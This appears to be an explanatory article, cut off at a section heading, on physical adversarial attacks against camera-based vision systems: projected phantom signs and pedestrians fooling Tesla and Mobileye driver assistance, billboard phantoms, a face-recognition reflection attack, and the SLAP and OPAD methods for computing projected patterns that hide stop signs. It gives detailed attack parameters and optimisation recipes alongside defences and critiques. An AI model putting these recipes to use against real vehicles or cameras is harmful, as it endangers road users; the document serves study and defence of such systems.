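# Light, projection and camera-sensor attacks on vision systems

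## How a camera makes an image, and where an attack can enter

Light, projection and camera-sensor attacks are ways to deceive a computer vision system through its camera. The attacker interferes while the camera is forming the image, for instance by projecting a pattern onto a road sign, pointing a lamp at the lens or disturbing the sensor's circuits with radio waves. The attacker does not alter the software or the stored images. Most published experiments concern cars that use cameras to warn, brake or steer; others concern surveillance, face recognition and thermal cameras. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input to a model that has already been trained.

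That model is usually a classifier, which assigns one label to an image or to a cropped part of it, or an object detector, which finds the objects in an image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. Both take an array of numbers as input, and light goes through several steps before it becomes those numbers. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 42 security papers on autonomous-vehicle cameras and found that much of the research overlooks these steps.

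### From the scene to the sensor

Every surface in view reflects part of the light that falls on it, and lamps, screens and the sky add light of their own. The lens focuses some of this light on the sensor, but dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter some of it, and reflections between the glass elements send a little to the wrong place. Photographers call the result flare. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), a simulation study of night driving, reports that modern coatings reflect less than 1 percent of the light at each surface. A reflected ray must bounce at least twice to reach the sensor, so any one pair of surfaces typically contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the source's intensity. But a headlamp at night can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near it, so even a ten-thousandth of its light can outshine them.

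Silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red, at about 780 to 1,000 nanometres, and which people cannot see. Many cameras therefore carry an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor, already a common remedy when Fossum (1998), in *Digital Camera System on a Chip*, described the first generation of modern sensors. Where the filter is weak or absent, an attacker can use light that no bystander will see, and *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) belongs to a growing line of work that does so. (Thermal cameras, which record the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, use different detectors and fall outside this description.)

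A bare photodiode, the light-sensitive element of a pixel, responds to red and blue light alike. To recover colour, manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of filters, most often the Bayer pattern, a repeating two-by-two tile of one red, one blue and two green filters. Car cameras often use variants that replace some of the coloured filters with clear ones. Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence that took the filter mosaic into account.

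Photons that pass through the filter release electrons in the photodiode, which stores their charge. The textbook chapter *Sensors* compares each photodiode to a small bucket. At the end of the exposure, the electronics convert the charge to a voltage and the voltage to a number, which is very nearly proportional to the amount of light that fell on the pixel. Once the bucket is full, the pixel is saturated, and more light does not change the number.

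### Reading the sensor

The two main kinds of sensor, CCD and CMOS, differ in how they measure the stored charge. A CCD (charge-coupled device) moves the charge across the chip, step by step, to a single amplifier at the edge. *Digital Image Sensor Evolution and New Frontiers* (Fossum, Teranishi and Theuwissen, 2024) calculates that a packet of charge in a six-megapixel CCD makes up to about 17,000 such steps. A CMOS sensor (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor, the technology used in ordinary computer chips) has an amplifier in every pixel, so it measures the charge in place, row by row. It is cheaper and faster than a CCD and uses less power. Sony announced the end of its CCD production in 2015, and the same paper puts the output of CMOS sensors at five to seven billion a year.

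A CCD has a global shutter, meaning that it exposes all its rows at the same time. Most CMOS sensors have a rolling shutter. Because they read row by row, each row starts and ends its exposure slightly later than the row above. A spinning propeller's blades look bent in the image because the lower rows record them later. A brief flash brightens only the rows that are collecting light when it fires, leaving a band across the picture. Mains lamps, which flicker 100 to 120 times a second, can leave stripes, and an attacker can produce such stripes on purpose with a light that flickers fast enough. Global-shutter CMOS sensors exist, but they need extra circuitry in every pixel, and Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, considered them often uneconomical for consumer cameras.

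### From raw readings to a finished picture

A single exposure often cannot capture detail in both a headlamp and the road beside it. High dynamic range (HDR) imaging captures a wider range of brightness in one of two ways. Some sensors put a large and a small photodiode in each pixel. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small one was 100 times less sensitive and still recorded detail where flare had saturated the large one. Other cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, which works only if the lighting doesn't change between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits this requirement.

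An image signal processor (ISP), part hardware and part software, then turns the raw readings into a picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes the usual steps. The ISP subtracts the small signal that the sensor produces even in darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and corrects for the loss of light towards the corners. Demosaicing then estimates the two colours that each pixel did not measure, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are interpolated. White balance divides each colour channel by the lighting's estimated colour. Tone mapping compresses raw values from 10 to 14 bits (up to 16,384 levels) to 8 to 10 bits (as few as 256 levels). Noise reduction, resizing and compression follow.

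The order of the steps varies between manufacturers, and many of the algorithms are proprietary, but *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists much the same steps for a conventional ISP. Software at the end of the chain often uses the finished image to set the exposure and gain for the next one.

### A simple model of a pixel

Light from separate sources adds up, wavelength by wavelength. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this to write down the value of a pixel in a scene with ordinary lighting and one lamp under the attacker's control. With wavelength made explicit, and with a term for whatever enters inside the camera, their equation becomes:

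$$V=\min\left\{V_{\max},\; g\left[\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T}\!\!\int R(\lambda)\,\bigl(A(\lambda)+P(\lambda,t)\bigr)\,S(\lambda)\,d\lambda\,dt+N\right]\right\}$$

*V* is the recorded value and *V*<sub>max</sub> the highest value the pixel can give. *R* is the reflectance of the surface, the share of light it sends back at each wavelength λ. *A* is the ambient light and *P* the light the attacker shines on the surface. *S* is the sensitivity of the sensor behind its filters, *T* the exposure time and *g* the gain, or amplification. *N* is any signal that did not come from the surface, such as stray light from a lamp aimed at the lens or charge from electrical interference.

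Since *P* is never negative, projected light can only raise *V*. A sign might have white letters that reflect 80 percent of the light and a dark border that reflects 10 percent. Under 100 units of ambient light, if we ignore gain and colour, the camera records 80 for the letters and 10 for the border. A projector would have to add 700 units of light to the border to make it as bright as the letters, and no projector can darken the letters to 10.

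The surface's colour also limits the attack, because a surface reflects only some wavelengths. A green pattern projected onto pure red paint would barely show up. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) found a bright red shirt hard to attack because its red channel was already too strong, and an apple hard to attack because it was shiny. Fabric and other rough surfaces were easier. According to *SLAP* (2020), the colour the camera records also depends on the projector's strength and distance, the ambient light and the exposure setting.

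A projector can't darken an object, but an attacker can partly work around this by first lighting the whole object with uniform grey. The pattern can then dip below the grey as well as rise above it. Gnanasambandam and colleagues did this, and *VIPA* (2026) also starts from a grey-lit scene. In the example above, 50 units of grey light raise the white letters to 120. The pattern can then lower them to 80, the level the ambient light alone produces, but no further.

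A shadow instead reduces *A*, so it can only darken. If it blocks half the light, 80 and 10 become 40 and 5. The ratio between the two stays the same, so the sign remains legible in principle, but the signal is weaker relative to the noise. Liu and colleagues estimate that in night driving a small pixel may collect only a few dozen photons per exposure. The random variation in a photon count is about its square root, so a count of 36 varies by about 6, or a sixth of the signal.

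Saturation permanently removes information from the image. Suppose that *V*<sub>max</sub> is 255 and that a beam into the lens adds 100 to two pixels that would otherwise read 80 and 10. They now read 180 and 110. The contrast has faded, but the difference of 70 is intact, and software could subtract the haze. If the beam adds 250 instead, the sums are 330 and 260, so both pixels read 255 and no later step can recover which was brighter.

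These limits apply to a single exposure at fixed settings. They can fail to hold for the finished picture, because later stages react to what the sensor records. *GhostImage* (2020) used a projector to create false images by reflection inside the lens. As the projector grew brighter, automatic exposure control dimmed the real object much more than the false image. With HDR merging, added light can even darken the picture. On the Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera, Domeke and colleagues found that continuous light and flashes at random frequencies brightened the picture, but their regular pulses left it darker than it was with no attack.

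### What an attack aims at, and what counts as success

A perturbation is the change that an attack makes to the image. A classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. *VIPA* uses the standard definitions: an untargeted attack succeeds when the output is any label other than the true one, and a targeted attack succeeds only when the output is the label the attacker picked in advance. If the camera is pointed at a stop sign, an untargeted attack succeeds if the output is "yield" or "billboard". In 2021, Gnanasambandam and colleagues ran a targeted attack outdoors in which projected light caused a real metal stop sign to be classified as a 30 speed limit sign.

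Object detectors are also open to hiding attacks, which stop the detector from drawing a box around an object. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) counts these as untargeted. They deserve their own name because a car may still brake for a mislabelled obstacle but cannot respond to one its software has not detected. Detectors can also report an object where there is none.

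Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Wei and colleagues describe a common method in which the attacker trains a substitute model on those outputs, develops an attack against the substitute, and relies on the same attack working on the original model. In a gray-box attack, the attacker's knowledge falls between these two extremes.

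Attackers who target cameras are often worse off than the usual black-box attacker. The attacker in Köhler and colleagues' scenario sees no output from the camera and cannot synchronise with it, so cannot choose where in the frame the stripes fall. But an attacker can know about the camera without knowing about the model, and this one can look up the sensor's timing in a public datasheet.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the goal. The percentages alone are not comparable, because what counts as an attempt varies so much. Köhler and colleagues reported hiding up to 75 percent of objects, while Sayles and colleagues reported a targeted success rate of 84 percent for a single coffee mug across varied conditions. For one Wyze camera, Domeke and colleagues reported both extreme darkening in 33.7 percent of frames and a low-visibility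 response from the camera in 10 of 10 trials.

An attack that succeeds on most individual frames may still have little effect on the road. If it fools the system on each frame independently with a probability of 90 percent, the probability that it does so on ten frames in a row is only 35 percent. Real frames are not independent, and tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, can either remove an error or prolong it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an analysis of 121 papers on autonomous vehicles, grade attacks by how continuously they succeed across frames and warn that success against one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle as a whole.

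### The entry points

Wei and colleagues sort physical attacks by whether they change the object, the camera or the space between. Their scheme puts flickering light under "camera" even though the attacker never touches the camera. Kühr and colleagues separate where an attack enters from where it takes effect, and found that nearly all attacks on the sensor enter through the physical world. The table sorts attacks by entry point. Its distances are the bands Kühr and colleagues used to group experiments in their 2024 review. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines marks on the lens, a passive kind of attack that the review did not cover.

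| Entry point | Part of the model it changes | What the attacker needs | What a bystander would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on an object | *P*, or *A* for a shadow | A clear line to the object and enough power to compete with ambient light; under 10 to under 100 metres | A pattern, tint, bright spot or shadow on the object, which vanishes with the light |
| Light into the lens | *N* | A clear line to the lens and good aim; ordinary equipment is enough for plain blinding; under 1 to under 10 metres | A bright source pointing at the camera; the object looks normal |
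| Timing | *P* or *N*, varying within the exposure or between exposures | A light that switches rapidly, often purpose-built; no access to the camera; mostly under 10 metres | Apparently steady light if the flicker is fast enough, otherwise flashing |
| Invisible wavelengths | *P* or *N*, where *S* extends beyond human vision | An infrared source and a camera that does not filter it out; under 0.1 to under 10 metres | Nothing on the object or in the beam, though the equipment may be in view |
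| Lens surface | The path of all light on its way to the sensor | Access to the lens, once, to attach or scratch something | A small mark on the lens, visible from close by; nothing on the object |
| Electronics | *N* as charge, or the position of a movable lens | A transmitter or sound source, usually specialised; under 1 metre for radio interference, under 0.1 metre for sound | No change in the scene; equipment close to the camera, perhaps a sound |

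## Phantom objects projected on roads or shown on billboards

A phantom is a flat image of an object, projected or shown on a screen, that a vision system detects as a real object. It is the simplest way to attack a camera with light, because the attacker only has to show a picture. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested phantoms on two commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS), Tesla's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630 PRO. Autopilot steers and brakes the car under the driver's supervision, while the Mobileye, a windscreen camera with a small display, only warns the driver.

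### Why a flat picture is enough

A camera records the direction that light comes from, but not the distance it has travelled. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* forms an image of height

$$y=f\,\frac{H}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length of the lens. A picture of height *h* at distance *z* forms an image of the same height whenever *h/z* equals *H/Z*. A stop sign 75 centimetres tall and 30 metres away therefore covers as many rows of the sensor as a 5-centimetre picture of it two metres away. If the colours and brightness are also close, the two images are nearly the same array of numbers.

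A person would still notice that the sign glows, that bricks show through it or that it hangs in a tree. Object detectors tend to miss such clues because of their training. The training images show real pedestrians, cars and signs, each with a label, and training adjusts the model until it finds them reliably. If no image shows a projected pedestrian labelled as a fake, training doesn't penalise the model for accepting one. The 2020 team describes detectors as feature matchers, which accept a phantom because it has the outline, edges and colours of the real object. Ordinary advertisements can cause the same error. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows standard detectors drawing boxes around people pictured on a billboard and on the side of a bus.

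A phantom needs no optimisation because it exploits what any good detector is designed to do, whereas patterns computed to mislead a particular model require access to that model or a substitute. Any preparation depends on the surface. The researchers projected the picture unchanged on walls, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*. On the road, they had to warp the figure so that it looked upright from the car, and brighten it because asphalt reflects little light. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses the same kind of distortion, known as anamorphic, in road art that detectors report as vehicles.

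### The tests on a Tesla and a Mobileye

For the pedestrian test, the team closed a road, projected a figure onto it and drove a Tesla Model X towards the figure with cruise control set to 18 mph. The dashboard displayed a pedestrian, and the car automatically braked to 14 mph. The team presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate over repeated drives. Threatpost also describes a test from the same project in which projected lane lines made the Tesla veer towards the oncoming lane.

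The researchers then measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. They made 24 videos of a stop sign for a projector that ran at 24 frames per second. The sign appeared for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) of each second in the first video, two consecutive frames in the second, and so on up to the full second. Within each video, the sign appeared one frame later every second so that the result would not depend on lucky timing. They projected the videos onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and calculated the share of appearances that the car detected.

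The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The evidence for this is limited because the design included few appearances of long signs, from 14 for a sign of 11 frames down to one for a sign that filled the whole second. If the team played each video once, the result is based on 105 appearances, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97 percent or higher. A sign on a white screen two metres away is also much easier to see than one on a wall or billboard across a road.

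In 416 milliseconds, a car travels about 3.3 metres at 18 mph and 6.9 metres at 60 km/h. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, a report on the team's 2021 conference talk, explains that driver-assistance systems wait before reacting so that dirt on a lens, for example, does not set them off. A longer wait would filter out more brief phantoms, but it would also delay braking for real obstacles. During a one-second wait at 60 km/h, a car would travel almost 17 metres, and an attacker could still defeat the filter by leaving the picture up for longer.

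The Mobileye needed less time. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED article from October 2020, gives the Mobileye's threshold as an eighth of a second, or about two metres of travel at 60 km/h. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, found that 100 milliseconds was enough and that anything shorter failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. Both figures are well above the "few milliseconds" in the abstract of *Phantom of the ADAS*, and a driver looking at the right spot could see a sign shown for either length of time.

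The 2021 paper also tested which projected signs the Mobileye would recognise. The researchers drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h towards a screen and changed one property of the projected sign at a time. Colour made no difference, and even a black-and-white speed limit sign worked. The device ignored speed limits on a triangle, a star and five other wrong outlines, as well as signs less than 16 centimetres across. When the team projected 21 speed limits that real signs don't use, the device displayed a limit for only six of them, reading 69 as 60, 88 as 80 and 180 as 110. The Mobileye therefore checked some properties of a sign, but not whether it was a physical object. Projection worked at every hour of the day, though best in the evening and at night. In a final test in city streets, a drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building where the limit was 30, and the Mobileye displayed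 90.

### Phantoms in advertisements

An attacker who uses a roadside screen doesn't need to bring a projector. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign for 500 milliseconds into one corner of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. They played the video on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it on Autopilot. The car, which had a newer generation of on-board computer than the car in the pedestrian test, stopped in the road. The researchers had also written an algorithm to find the parts of a video where viewers are least likely to notice the sign.

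The researchers told WIRED that the method would carry over easily to a highway billboard, but they did not test one. A billboard differs in size, distance and angle from a television standing in the car's own lane, and the attacker would first have to break into the billboard's computer.

*bAdvertisement* used a printed lottery advertisement. The researchers changed one of its numbers from 35 to 30, because the Mobileye recognised 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h signs. They fixed the print to the back of a car and followed it around a closed car park. The Mobileye reported a 30 km/h limit, and also a 50 km/h limit from a winning number that was already in the original advertisement.

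Vision systems can also mistake pictures for real objects without an attacker, and such mistakes have caused at least one crash. In May 2024 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto concluded that one of its L9 Pro cars had braked on a highway in Hubei because it mistook a truck pictured on a billboard for a real one. The driver behind could not avoid hitting it. Yicai's *Li Auto Car's Smart Driving System Misjudgment* adds that a Li Auto L7 had braked for a picture of a runner a year earlier. The L9 was travelling at just under 50 mph, according to The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car*, and the company promised to improve the software. The crash is stronger evidence of the danger of phantoms than the campus demonstration, because it involved a production car in traffic at highway speed and a picture that nobody had designed to deceive it.

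### Why the other sensors did not overrule the camera

The Model X in the 2020 tests had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. A picture on asphalt has no body to reflect radio waves or sound, so those sensors could not detect it. The car still reacted to the picture, and *Demo* concludes from this that it gave the camera priority over the other sensors. Ben Nassi described the policy to WIRED as "better safe than sorry".

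There are good reasons for a car to act on what its camera detects even when its other sensors don't confirm it. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres. Radar reaches much further, but an expert told Yicai that the radars in driver-assistance systems are less sensitive to stationary objects. The lack of an echo is therefore weak evidence that the road is clear. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera misses 1 percent of real pedestrians and a radar misses 10 percent of those who stand still. If their errors are independent and the car brakes only when both detect a pedestrian, it will fail to brake for about 11 percent of those standing still. Nassi told WIRED that a car that ignored everything its other sensors could not validate would probably have some accidents.

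Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the self-driving company Cruise, replied that lidar removes the problem. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so changing the image on a billboard does not affect it. Miller said the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, none of which the Ben-Gurion team had tested. His argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected on a road, because lidar would find only flat ground there. It is weaker for road signs. A real sign is also a flat panel, and only a camera can read it, so the lidar return from a billboard or a printed sign would not reveal that the sign is fake.

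OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes a trial in which a man wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it brought Waymo robotaxis, which have lidar, to a halt. Carscoops reports that the trick also worked from the pavement, though less consistently at night. The man suspected that the car took him for a construction worker holding up a sign, in which case stopping was the right response to what its sensors detected.

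Neither Mobileye nor Tesla accepted that its system had a security flaw. When the researchers first contacted them in 2019, Mobileye answered that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", because the system had detected an image of a sign and accepted it. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers dropped that test from their first paper and said the feature had not affected the braking for the pedestrian or the swerve towards the oncoming lane. In October 2020 Tesla wrote to them that Autopilot is "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver" whose hands are on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, objected that people do not use it that way. Attention would also help less than Tesla implied, because a driver can override a sudden stop only after it has begun,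 and the Li Auto crash happened behind the car that braked.

### GhostBusters

The team's own defence, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. It leaves the object detector unchanged and checks each road sign the detector reports. It crops the sign and its surroundings from the frame, prepares four versions of the crop, and gives each to a small neural network trained on one kind of clue.

| Network | What it receives | What can reveal a phantom |
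|---|---|---|
| Light | The brightness of each pixel, taken as the highest of its red, green and blue values | A projected sign gives off more light than a painted one reflects |
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign itself masked out | The sign hangs in the sky or stands in the middle of the road |
| Surface | The sign alone, in full colour | Leaves or bricks show through |
| Depth | The apparent motion of each part of the image between frames | The sign and its background shift together, as parts of one flat surface |

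Each of the four networks outputs the activations of one of its inner layers, a list of numbers that holds more detail than a verdict of real or fake. A fifth network, the combiner, takes the four lists joined together and decides whether the object is real. The researchers chose this design because a single network would learn to rely mainly on brightness, the most obvious clue, and would fail when brightness was uninformative. On 90 percent of the samples, at least one of the four networks gave a different answer from the others.

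To train and test the system, the team drove through city streets at night with a dashcam to record real signs, and then past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters detected 99.4 percent of the phantoms at a threshold where it rejected no real signs. A single network trained on the whole task detected 97.6 percent under the same condition. An earlier version with three networks and no depth check also detected 97.6 percent but wrongly rejected 2 percent of real objects, according to *Phantom Menace*. The final system took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for driving.

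The researchers also placed GhostBusters behind seven published sign detectors. On their own, the detectors accepted between 81.2 and 99.7 percent of the phantoms. The team reports that adding GhostBusters cut the attack success rate to 0.01 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the true positive rate, which leaves 0.6 percent of phantoms undetected, sixty times as many. The team used two decision thresholds, and the 0.01 percent figure may belong to the more permissive one. The team also reports an average fall from about 90 percent to under 1 percent, which fits the rest of the data better.

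All the phantoms in these tests were road signs, so the results do not show whether the method would have caught the phantom pedestrian that slowed the Tesla. Depth should help more there, because a real person stands out from the background, whereas a real sign is as flat as its projection. The phantoms also came from a projector at night, and the test images came from the same recordings as the training images. A billboard is smooth and stands where drivers expect signs, and a phantom printed on it reflects daylight just as a real sign does, so the light network has nothing to detect. The tests produced no false positives, but even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, that result would still allow an error rate of about one sign in 1,700. These errors matter because a car that ignores a real stop sign is more dangerous than one that stops for a fake.

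The team tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it, using eight standard white-box attacks. The combined system was on average more than 50 percent more accurate than its individual networks. An attacker with a projector has less freedom than one who can edit pixels, because a smooth surface that passes one check may be in a place that fails another.

### Tests since 2020

Two 2024 papers that cite *Phantom of the ADAS* present further phantom detectors, PhaDe for autonomous vehicles and DeGhost for autonomous recognition systems in general. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small research vehicles, each with a neural network that turned the camera image directly into a point to steer towards. The team made ten runs for each kind of attack, and each run had five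 seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack.

The false lines shifted the steering command by 0.27 on average, on the vehicle's own scale. Software that tampered directly with the steering output shifted it by 0.72. The projection left the frame rate within 4 percent of normal and did not increase processing time, so a monitor for unusual computing load would not detect it. The trials confirm that a recent camera-only system still follows projected lines. They are weak evidence about cars on the road, because the vehicles moved at 1 to 2 metres per second under controlled lighting and had a single camera, with no other sensor to check it against.

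No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 projector and billboard tests on a current production car. The closest test is in a March 2025 video by the engineer Mark Rober, which OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) lists as an AI incident. Rober built a wall across a road and painted it to look like the road continuing. According to ZME Science's *A Cartoonish Crash Test Raises Real Questions About Tesla's Autopilot*, a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the wall at 40 mph, while a car with lidar stopped. The painting hid a real obstacle, whereas a phantom attack creates the appearance of one that isn't there. The test therefore shows that a recent Tesla could still mistake a flat picture for a scene with depth, but not whether the car would brake for a projected pedestrian. The thresholds of 416 and 125 milliseconds describe products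 from 2020 and can't be assumed to apply to today's cars.

### The Ghost Attack on face recognition

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, apply the idea to face recognition with Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion from the nineteenth century. In the theatre, a sheet of angled glass reflects a hidden, brightly lit actor, who seems to stand among the others on stage. Here the glass stands between the camera and the attacker's face and reflects another person's face from a tablet. The camera records a mixture:

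$$I_{\text{captured}}=(1-R)\,I_{\text{face}}+R\,I_{\text{ghost}}$$

*R* is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9 percent in this set-up. If the tablet is as bright as the face, the camera receives 91 parts of the face and 9 of the ghost. If the tablet is ten times as bright, the strongest setting in the study, the camera receives 91 parts of the face and 90 of the ghost. So even at that setting, it records a nearly equal blend of the real person and the target.

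This helps to explain why impersonation mostly failed. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested five face-matching models on 8,482 frames of 100 people. At a threshold that would let through 5 percent of ordinary impostors, the models accepted at most 9.3 percent of frames as the projected person. At a stricter threshold that would let through 1 percent, the highest figure was 7.3 percent, a clearer effect relative to the impostor rate. The paper's headline rate of 32.75 percent, for the ArcFace model, consists mostly of matches with a third person who appeared in neither image. The attack worked better as a disguise. At the looser threshold, the models recognised the original person in only 37 to 62 percent of frames.

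The paper also reports that the attack evades liveness detectors, which are supposed to distinguish a live face from a photograph or a screen. For reproducibility, however, the researchers photographed faces displayed on a laptop instead of live faces, and the three detectors wrongly passed 90 to 95 percent of those frames as live before any ghost appeared. With the ghost at full strength, two of the three rejected more frames than they had without it.

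## Computed patterns projected onto real objects

A projector can also make a vision system misread a real object. The attacker calculates a pattern of coloured patches and projects it onto a stop sign, for example, so that a detector misses the sign or a classifier mislabels it. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The pattern exploits the weights of a particular network, so it doesn't have to look like a recognisable object, as a phantom does.

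The attacker computes the pattern by adjusting the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on fixed images. The attacker uses the gradient, a list of how much the "stop sign" score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, to alter the image in many small steps until the score falls below the detection threshold. On a computer, any pixel can take any value, but a projector can only add light to a surface that already has a colour. In a demonstration by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, an uncorrected digital pattern left the classifier's answer unchanged. The attacker therefore has to predict what the camera will record.

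### SLAP: hiding a stop sign

*SLAP*, whose final version appeared in 2021, based this prediction on measurements. The researchers projected 27 plain colours, one at a time, onto a real 60-centimetre stop sign and filmed it with a webcam. They took the median of ten frames for each colour to remove sensor noise, and left ten frames without projection between colours because the camera needs several frames to adjust. The recording took less than two minutes.

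Each measurement links the paint colour, the projected colour and the colour the camera recorded. The team trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the other two, with an error below 1 percent per colour channel. Projection could produce blue tones on the white parts of the sign, but the red parts stayed some shade of red.

The team then joined this colour model to the detector and adjusted the projected image *w* to minimise

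$$\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\Bigl[J\bigl(f(t+m\cdot\mathcal P(x,w))\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\lVert \mathcal P(x,w)-x\rVert_p+\mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here *x* is the unlit sign and 𝒫(*x*, *w*) is the colour model's prediction of the sign under the projection. The operation *m* places the sign in a road scene *t* at a random size, angle and brightness. The detector is *f*, and *J* adds up its scores for "stop sign". Averaging over many random scenes, written 𝔼, favours a pattern that works from many viewpoints. The second term, weighted by λ, limits how much the sign's appearance changes. The last term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring patches, which a camera would blur.

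The random scenes covered viewing angles up to 30 degrees and signs from 25 to 90 pixels across. Brightness varied by only 13 levels out of 255, so the team measured the colours again and computed a new pattern for each level of room lighting. Computing each pattern took less than ten minutes on a graphics card.

For the indoor tests, the projector stood two metres from the sign and cast about 800 lux of white light on it. (Lux measures the light falling on a surface; an office has about 500.) The team filmed the sign with a phone from distances of 1 to 12 metres. The table shows the share of frames in which each network failed to recognise the sign under the pattern computed for that network. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors, while LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are classifiers that receive a cropped image of the sign.

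| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% | 100.0% | 85.7% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 100.0% | 48.0% |
| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% | 97.4% | 43.7% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% | 7.2% |

The attack would rarely have worked on Mask R-CNN even at sunset on a clear day, when the light level is about 400 lux. That network sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone, but it took about 14 times as long per image as YOLOv3. LISA-CNN's high figures include some errors that the attack didn't cause, since the network also missed a few signs when the projector was off.

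The team repeated the test on a private road shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, using the patterns they had computed indoors. A car with its headlights on approached the sign at 10 to 15 km/h, and the phone inside the car filmed the sign from 18 metres down to about 7. The two classifiers failed in every frame, and the two detectors failed in more than 77 percent of frames. An attacker could therefore prepare patterns in advance and choose one to suit the light.

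Some patterns also worked on a model the team had no access to. At 120 lux, patterns computed for YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN hid the sign from Google's Vision service in every frame tested. At 600 lux, the service missed the sign in 16 to 24 percent of frames, whichever network the pattern was computed for. The team reports no comparison with the projector off at those distances, so the attack may not have caused some of those misses.

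### OPAD and the colours a projector cannot produce

Gnanasambandam and colleagues named their 2021 method OPAD, for optical adversarial attack. Where *SLAP* fits a network to examples, OPAD uses an explicit equation for each pixel:

$$g=V\,\mathcal M(f)+b$$

The attacker sends the colour *f* to the projector, and the camera records *g*. The function ℳ describes how the projector distorts the brightness of each colour channel. The three-by-three matrix *V* describes how much of the projected red, green and blue light reaches each camera channel, and *b* is the contribution of the background light. Six calibration photographs are enough to estimate the whole model for a scene.

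The equation can be used to work out in advance which changes are impossible. Suppose the background supplies 100 units of light and the projector can add between 0 and 300. A pale panel that reflects 70 percent of the light can then produce readings from 70 to 280, while a dark panel that reflects 5 percent can produce only 5 to 20. A digital attack might require a reading of 50 from both. The projector would have to add 900 units to the dark panel, three times its maximum, and remove about 29 from the pale one, which a projector cannot do. If the attacker starts by projecting a uniform grey of 150 units, the pattern can shift the pale panel's reading by up to 105 in either direction, but the dark panel's by only 7.5.

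The same limits apply to each colour channel separately. Saturation also caps the range, so if the camera stops at 255, the light panel can't reach 280. As a defence, the OPAD paper suggests lighting important objects so that their key features are already close to saturation, but it does not test the idea.

OPAD corrects the pattern after every step to stay within the reachable colours. It converts the desired image back into projector settings, clips them to the range from zero to the maximum, and predicts the camera image again. It succeeded in 31 of 64 targeted attacks on four objects: all 16 on a cardigan, eight on a basketball, four on a mug and three on a teddy bear. Success varied much less between the two networks, with 17 successes out of 32 against one and 14 against the other. On a book, OPAD reached 10 of 15 target labels, compared with 3 for a simpler method that applied the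 same colour correction everywhere.

### More viewpoints, more models, and depth

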